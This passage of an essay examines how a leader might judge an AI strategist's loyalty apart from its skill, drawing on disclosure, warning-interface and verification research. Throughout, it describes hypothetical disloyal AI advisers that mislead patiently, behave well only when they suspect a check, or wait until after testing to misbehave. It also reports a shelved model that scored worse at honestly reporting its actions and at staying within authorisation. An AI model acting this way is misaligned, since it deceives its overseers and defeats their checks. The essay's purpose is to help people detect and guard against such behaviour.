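The evidence for structured free recall is mixed. Baltes, Bauer and Frensch (2007), in *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes*, found that raters who held a negative stereotype of Black men as managers gave Black men worse ratings, and that structured recall reduced this bias. But Sirabian (2017), in *Efficacy Of A Structured Free Recall Intervention To Improve Rating Quality*, compared structured recall with another kind of training and with no training, with 136 people in each group, and found no significant differences in halo errors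 or accuracy.

Stronger evidence supports a related method for reducing the effect of performance cues. In *Source-monitoring training*, Martell and Evans (2005) gave 224 people good or bad news about a group's performance and had them watch the group. They told some of these raters to report only behaviour they remembered in detail, not behaviour that merely felt familiar. This reduced the effect of the news and often eliminated it.

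The leader's office could apply the same principle by taking notes before outcomes are known. Suppose the strategist's fourth briefing left out an intelligence report that the neighbour was open to talks. If an aide writes this down the same day, the plan's later success can't make the omission look harmless. The notes might also record whether the strategist volunteered unwelcome facts or corrected its own mistakes.

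These methods make people rely on what they observed, but the leader may have observed nothing that bears on loyalty. If a form requires a benevolence score anyway, the halo effect may lead her to base it on the adviser's skill. The form should include a "no evidence" option, which may be the right answer after ten ordinary successes.

### Naming other explanations for good service

The leader might also reason wrongly that good service proves good motives. To counter this, her staff could list other explanations for the same advice before anyone discusses loyalty. The suspicion experiments described earlier suggest that the list should include ulterior motives, such as "the AI's maker wants to sell us air defences" or "its training may have taught it to prefer victory to peace".

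Nobody seems to have tested such a list with an AI adviser that has a long record of success. Even if it works, it can only cancel an unjustified rise in confidence. If the leader was 70% sure of the strategist's loyalty at the start, a list of possible motives doesn't justify dropping to 50%, because a clever aide can think of a bad motive for anyone.

The list is more useful if each motive comes with a prediction of when it would lead to bad advice. For example, a strategist that favours its maker's sales would advise badly when the best course is to buy nothing, and one that prefers victory would do so when the best course is to accept a draw. The staff can use these predictions to identify which future recommendations will help reveal the strategist's motives. They should write the predictions early, because after a crisis has ended well the leader may be too grateful to want them.

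### Disclosing conflicts of interest

The law could require the contractor behind the strategist to tell her that it sells air defences. Disclosure would give her a rival explanation that she might never have thought of, but it can also leave people worse off, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 147 students either estimated the value of the coins in six jars or advised those who did. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for more accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group, a bold note under the advice disclosed that the adviser profited from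 high estimates.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

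Disclosing a conflict raised the advice by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a change that could be due to chance. Their errors grew significantly, and the drop in their earnings narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Advisers with a conflict earned more when they disclosed it ($1.86 against $1.50), though this difference was also not quite significant.

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

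People tended to undervalue the jars, whose true average was $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators toward the truth. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $175,000 to $200,000. Advice averaged about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those with a disclosed one. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, but it again made the advice worse.

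People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push them in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

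Other researchers have found that disclosure can help, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three such lines of work in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so later feedback often exposed advice outside that range as a deliberate lie.

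Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection seems right for strategic advice. If the strategist recommends new air defences and no attack comes, nobody can show that the recommendation was dishonest. Reputation may not be enough either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

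Some of this may not apply to an AI. A strategist without feelings of guilt can't feel licensed to mislead, although its maker's employees can. But it could still exaggerate to offset the discount it expects the leader to apply, since that requires only a goal and a forecast of her reaction. The students could discount advice by subtracting $5 from an estimate, but the leader has no similar way to adjust a recommendation to withdraw two brigades. A contractor can also disclose only the conflicts it knows about, which won't include an aim that the strategist accidentally acquired in training.

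A second opinion helps more than a disclosure alone. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice. If the leader can find an adviser with nothing to sell, she could ask for that adviser's plan on the same page as the strategist's.

### Warnings during the conversation

Disclosure usually comes once, before the advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that warns people during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who had asked about money toward risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the AI might be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and participants could open a tag to see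 the tactic and the aim behind it.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an AI with a hidden aim moved unwarned participants 15.3 points toward the belief it was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100, but moved warned participants only 3.3 points. Warned participants were also much less inclined to think it had good intentions (3.51 out of 7, against 5.02 for unwarned participants). The paper also reports how participants rated the advice before and after they all learned the AI's hidden aim.

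| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | Unwarned, before | Unwarned, after | Warned, before | Warned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on some of it" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Even after both groups knew the same thing about the AI, the participants who had talked to it without warnings thought better of its advice than the others did. On average, they still rated its helpfulness at about the middle of the scale. Similarly, if the leader learned about the contractor's interests only after ten successes, that knowledge might not undo the impression those successes had made.

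The experiment doesn't show whether warnings help people tell good advisers from bad ones, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI. Nobody knows how the same warnings would affect trust in an honest one, and people may simply distrust whatever an interface flags. The warnings may also have lowered trust in AI assistants more widely. Warned participants' belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while unwarned participants' belief hardly changed.

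The interface also displayed the AI's plan, a tactic and an aim chosen before each reply. A leader would not have this help, because a disloyal strategist would have no reason to hand over its plan. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. A disloyal strategist might also avoid flattery and pressure, and a detector of manipulative language would not flag a calm, well-argued case for the wrong decision.

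Participants seldom addressed the AI's motives, even though they could see them. They disputed the substance of its replies in 28% of their messages and confronted its intentions in fewer than 5%. Disputing the substance may be enough when they know enough to do it. The leader can't dispute the eleventh recommendation on its merits before dawn, so she most needs to ask about the strategist's intentions.

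### Explanations that appeal to honesty or shared values

Designers could instead have the strategist give explanations that bear on its character. These might disclose where its data are biased, or cite the leader's decision to put civilian lives first as the reason for recommending withdrawal. This would at least give her something other than success to judge it by. The experiment by Park and colleagues showed that people respond to such reasons.

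A disloyal adviser can give the same explanations as a loyal one. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) distinguish how trustworthy an AI is from the cues that signal this to users. They warn that designers can manipulate these cues and that people often process them with quick rules of thumb. They cite a survey in which 2,500 people judged websites and mentioned a site's appearance more often than any other cue.

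Suppose a loyal strategist would appeal to the leader's values 95% of the time and a disloyal one 90% of the time. Hearing the appeal should raise her confidence in the strategist's loyalty from 70% to only 71%. Her confidence will probably rise more than that, in which case the appeal has made her judgment worse.

Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, which require some sacrifice from the technology's creators and so help guard against deception. For instance, the contractor could let the leader's own engineers test the strategist for months. To use invented figures, suppose the leader is 70% confident that the system is loyal, and that 60% of contractors with a loyal system would agree to this test but only 20% of those with a disloyal one. Agreement alone would then raise her confidence to about 88%. However, a contractor that wrongly believes its system is loyal would agree as readily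 as one that is right.

An explanation can also give her staff something to check. If the strategist says, "I left out talks because the neighbour's envoy has gone home," one phone call might settle whether that is true. The staff have no similar way to check an assurance that the strategist values peace.

### Institutions that make advice believable

Political scientists have studied how people can rely on speakers whose motives they can't judge. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked how voters who know little about an issue can still learn from others. Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out the formal argument. A speaker tells a listener that an option is better or worse than the alternative, and the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is informed or shares the listener's interests.

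In Lupia's model, without outside help, an informed speaker tells the truth if they share the listener's interests and lies if their interests are opposed. If the listener starts with no view either way, the chance that an informed speaker is right equals the chance that they share her interests, which is called *c*. At *c* = 0.5 the advice is worthless. Below 0.5, she can't rely on doing the opposite of what she hears, because a hostile speaker who foresaw this would tell the truth. Lupia shows that she can sensibly believe the speaker only if *c* is above 0.5 and the speaker might be informed.

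Three outside forces can take the place of known common interests. The first is verification, which the model treats as a probability *v* that the listener gets the truth whatever the speaker says. For an informed speaker, the chance that the message is right becomes

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *c*

If the leader thinks there is only a 40% chance that the strategist shares her interests, but there is a 50% chance of a reliable check, she can be 70% confident in the advice that reaches her.

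Penalties for lying change what an adviser wants to say. If a hostile adviser would gain 5 from a lie about the border, but the leader catches six lies in ten and imposes a penalty of 10 for each one caught, the average penalty for lying is 6 and the adviser does better to tell the truth. Requiring effort to speak works less directly. An adviser who makes the effort must care enough about the outcome to think it worthwhile, but the effort alone doesn't show which outcome they want.

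Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser, who might or might not have seen the coin, said "heads" or "tails" and earned money either when the predictor was right or when the predictor was wrong. Some trials added penalties, verification or a cost of speaking. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without knowing the details themselves.

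Competition between advisers helps too. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins had competing experts address people acting as jurors. The experts told the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions, although game theory predicted that competition would not make the experts truthful. Penalties for lying or the threat of verification improved decisions further.

Verification carries over best to an AI strategist, because checking its facts works whatever its motives are. But the check must be possible when it matters. On the eleventh recommendation *v* is close to zero, and a strategist that understands her deadline can infer this. Her staff could raise *v* by working through the likely withdrawals beforehand, during a quieter week.

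Penalties are less certain to work. Retraining or replacing an AI strategist deters it only if it has aims that replacement would frustrate. The threat of a fine or a lost contract does give the strategist's maker a reason to look for disloyalty before the leader finds it. Effort is hardly evidence of the strategist's loyalty, since it can write a 300-page analysis with very little, but a leader who is used to human staff may still read such an analysis as a sign of devotion.

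Adding a rival AI adviser would create competition only if the two advisers had different faults. Two systems trained in similar ways could share an unwanted aim and agree for that reason.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also test skill and conduct separately before a system reaches any leader. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and expected it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

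Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task, which is close to integrity. The other tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised. This has more to do with benevolence, though a system could also overstep its instructions through lack of skill.

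OpenAI did not let the model's expected skill make up for its conduct, and a newer model that was meant to do more had behaved worse on both tests. That is one case, but it counts against the assumption that skill and good conduct always improve together. Such tests can catch only misconduct that a model displays during testing, so a disloyal model that waited until afterward to misbehave would have passed. The leader would also be relying on the developer to judge its own product when releasing it would have been profitable.

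### A record with two columns

The leader's office can combine several of these methods in a record that keeps evidence of skill apart from evidence of loyalty. For each recommendation, an aide notes in one column what its success showed about skill, and in a second whether it was a diagnostic case for any of the listed motives. The aide should fill in the second column before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the list has the two motives suggested above, a bias toward the maker's sales and a preference for victory over peace. The record of the ten successes might look like this.

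| Recommendation | What success showed about skill | Was it a diagnostic case? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Move supplies before the snow | A good deal, since her staff expected two of the moves to fail | No. Either motive would favour getting supplies through |
| 5–6. Call two of the neighbour's bluffs | About as much as one success, since both relied on the same guess | No. A strategist that wanted victory would have done the same |
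| 7. Buy more air defences | Almost nothing, since no attack came | No. The maker profited |
| 8. Cancel the next order of air defences | Something, since her staff disagreed | Yes, for the maker's sales |
| 9. Reopen a border crossing | Little, since everyone expected it to work | No. It cost neither motive anything |
| 10. Reject a ceasefire that proved to be a trap | Something, since her staff had wanted to accept | No. A strategist that wanted victory would also have rejected it |

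In the first column, she might judge that the ten successes are worth about six independent trials. Using the earlier figures, she should then be about 92% sure, rather than 98%, that the strategist is highly skilled.

The second column has one useful entry, the cancelled order. Suppose again that she began 70% sure of the strategist's loyalty, with a 10% chance that it was disloyal and clumsy and a 20% chance that it was disloyal and patient. Ordinary successes equivalent to six trials raise her confidence to about 77%, mostly by ruling out the clumsy kind. If a patient disloyal strategist would have misled her about the cancelled order half the time, that case raises her confidence to about 87%. But her staff were checking the strategist's work. If a patient disloyal strategist would have suspected a check half the time and behaved well whenever it did, her confidence should rise only to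 about 82%. If such a strategist cared only about something much larger than one order, the case is no evidence of loyalty and she should stay at 77%.

These differences can change her decision. Suppose, as before, that a loyal strategist would be right about the border 80% of the time and a disloyal one would mislead her, and that a wrong withdrawal would do twice as much harm as a right one would do good. She should then follow the advice only if she is more than about 83% sure that the strategist is loyal. At 87% she should withdraw the brigades, and at 82% or 77% she should not. Her decision therefore depends on how she interprets a single cancelled order. The nine other successes could not have taken her past 83%, however impressive they were.

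The numbers are too rough to follow mechanically, and a record is useful only if it lists the right motives. Neither the cancelled order nor any of the ten recommendations tested whether the strategist prefers victory to peace, which may be the motive that matters most at the border. The staff can look for a test in the next minor dispute where a draw would be the best result and the strategist has no reason to expect its advice to be checked.

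### What suspicion costs

All of these methods can make the leader refuse good advice. Suppose she is 77% sure of the strategist's loyalty and refuses the eleventh recommendation because the possible loss is so large. Her decision is correct given what she knows, but there is still about a 62% chance that the advice was sound, and refusing sound advice could sometimes lead to deaths.

If the possible gain and loss are equal, refusing the strategist's advice is plainly a mistake, because following it would gain the leader almost a quarter of the stake on average. A leader who has learned to distrust every success might refuse anyway, which would be as much an error as trusting the strategist because it has been right ten times.

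Suspicion can also make the advice worse, as in Morris's model. If the strategist learns that her staff treat every proposal to buy air defences as a sign of disloyalty, it may stop proposing them, even when she needs them. An aide can reduce this risk by keeping the second column private and by marking a purchase as uninformative rather than as evidence of guilt.
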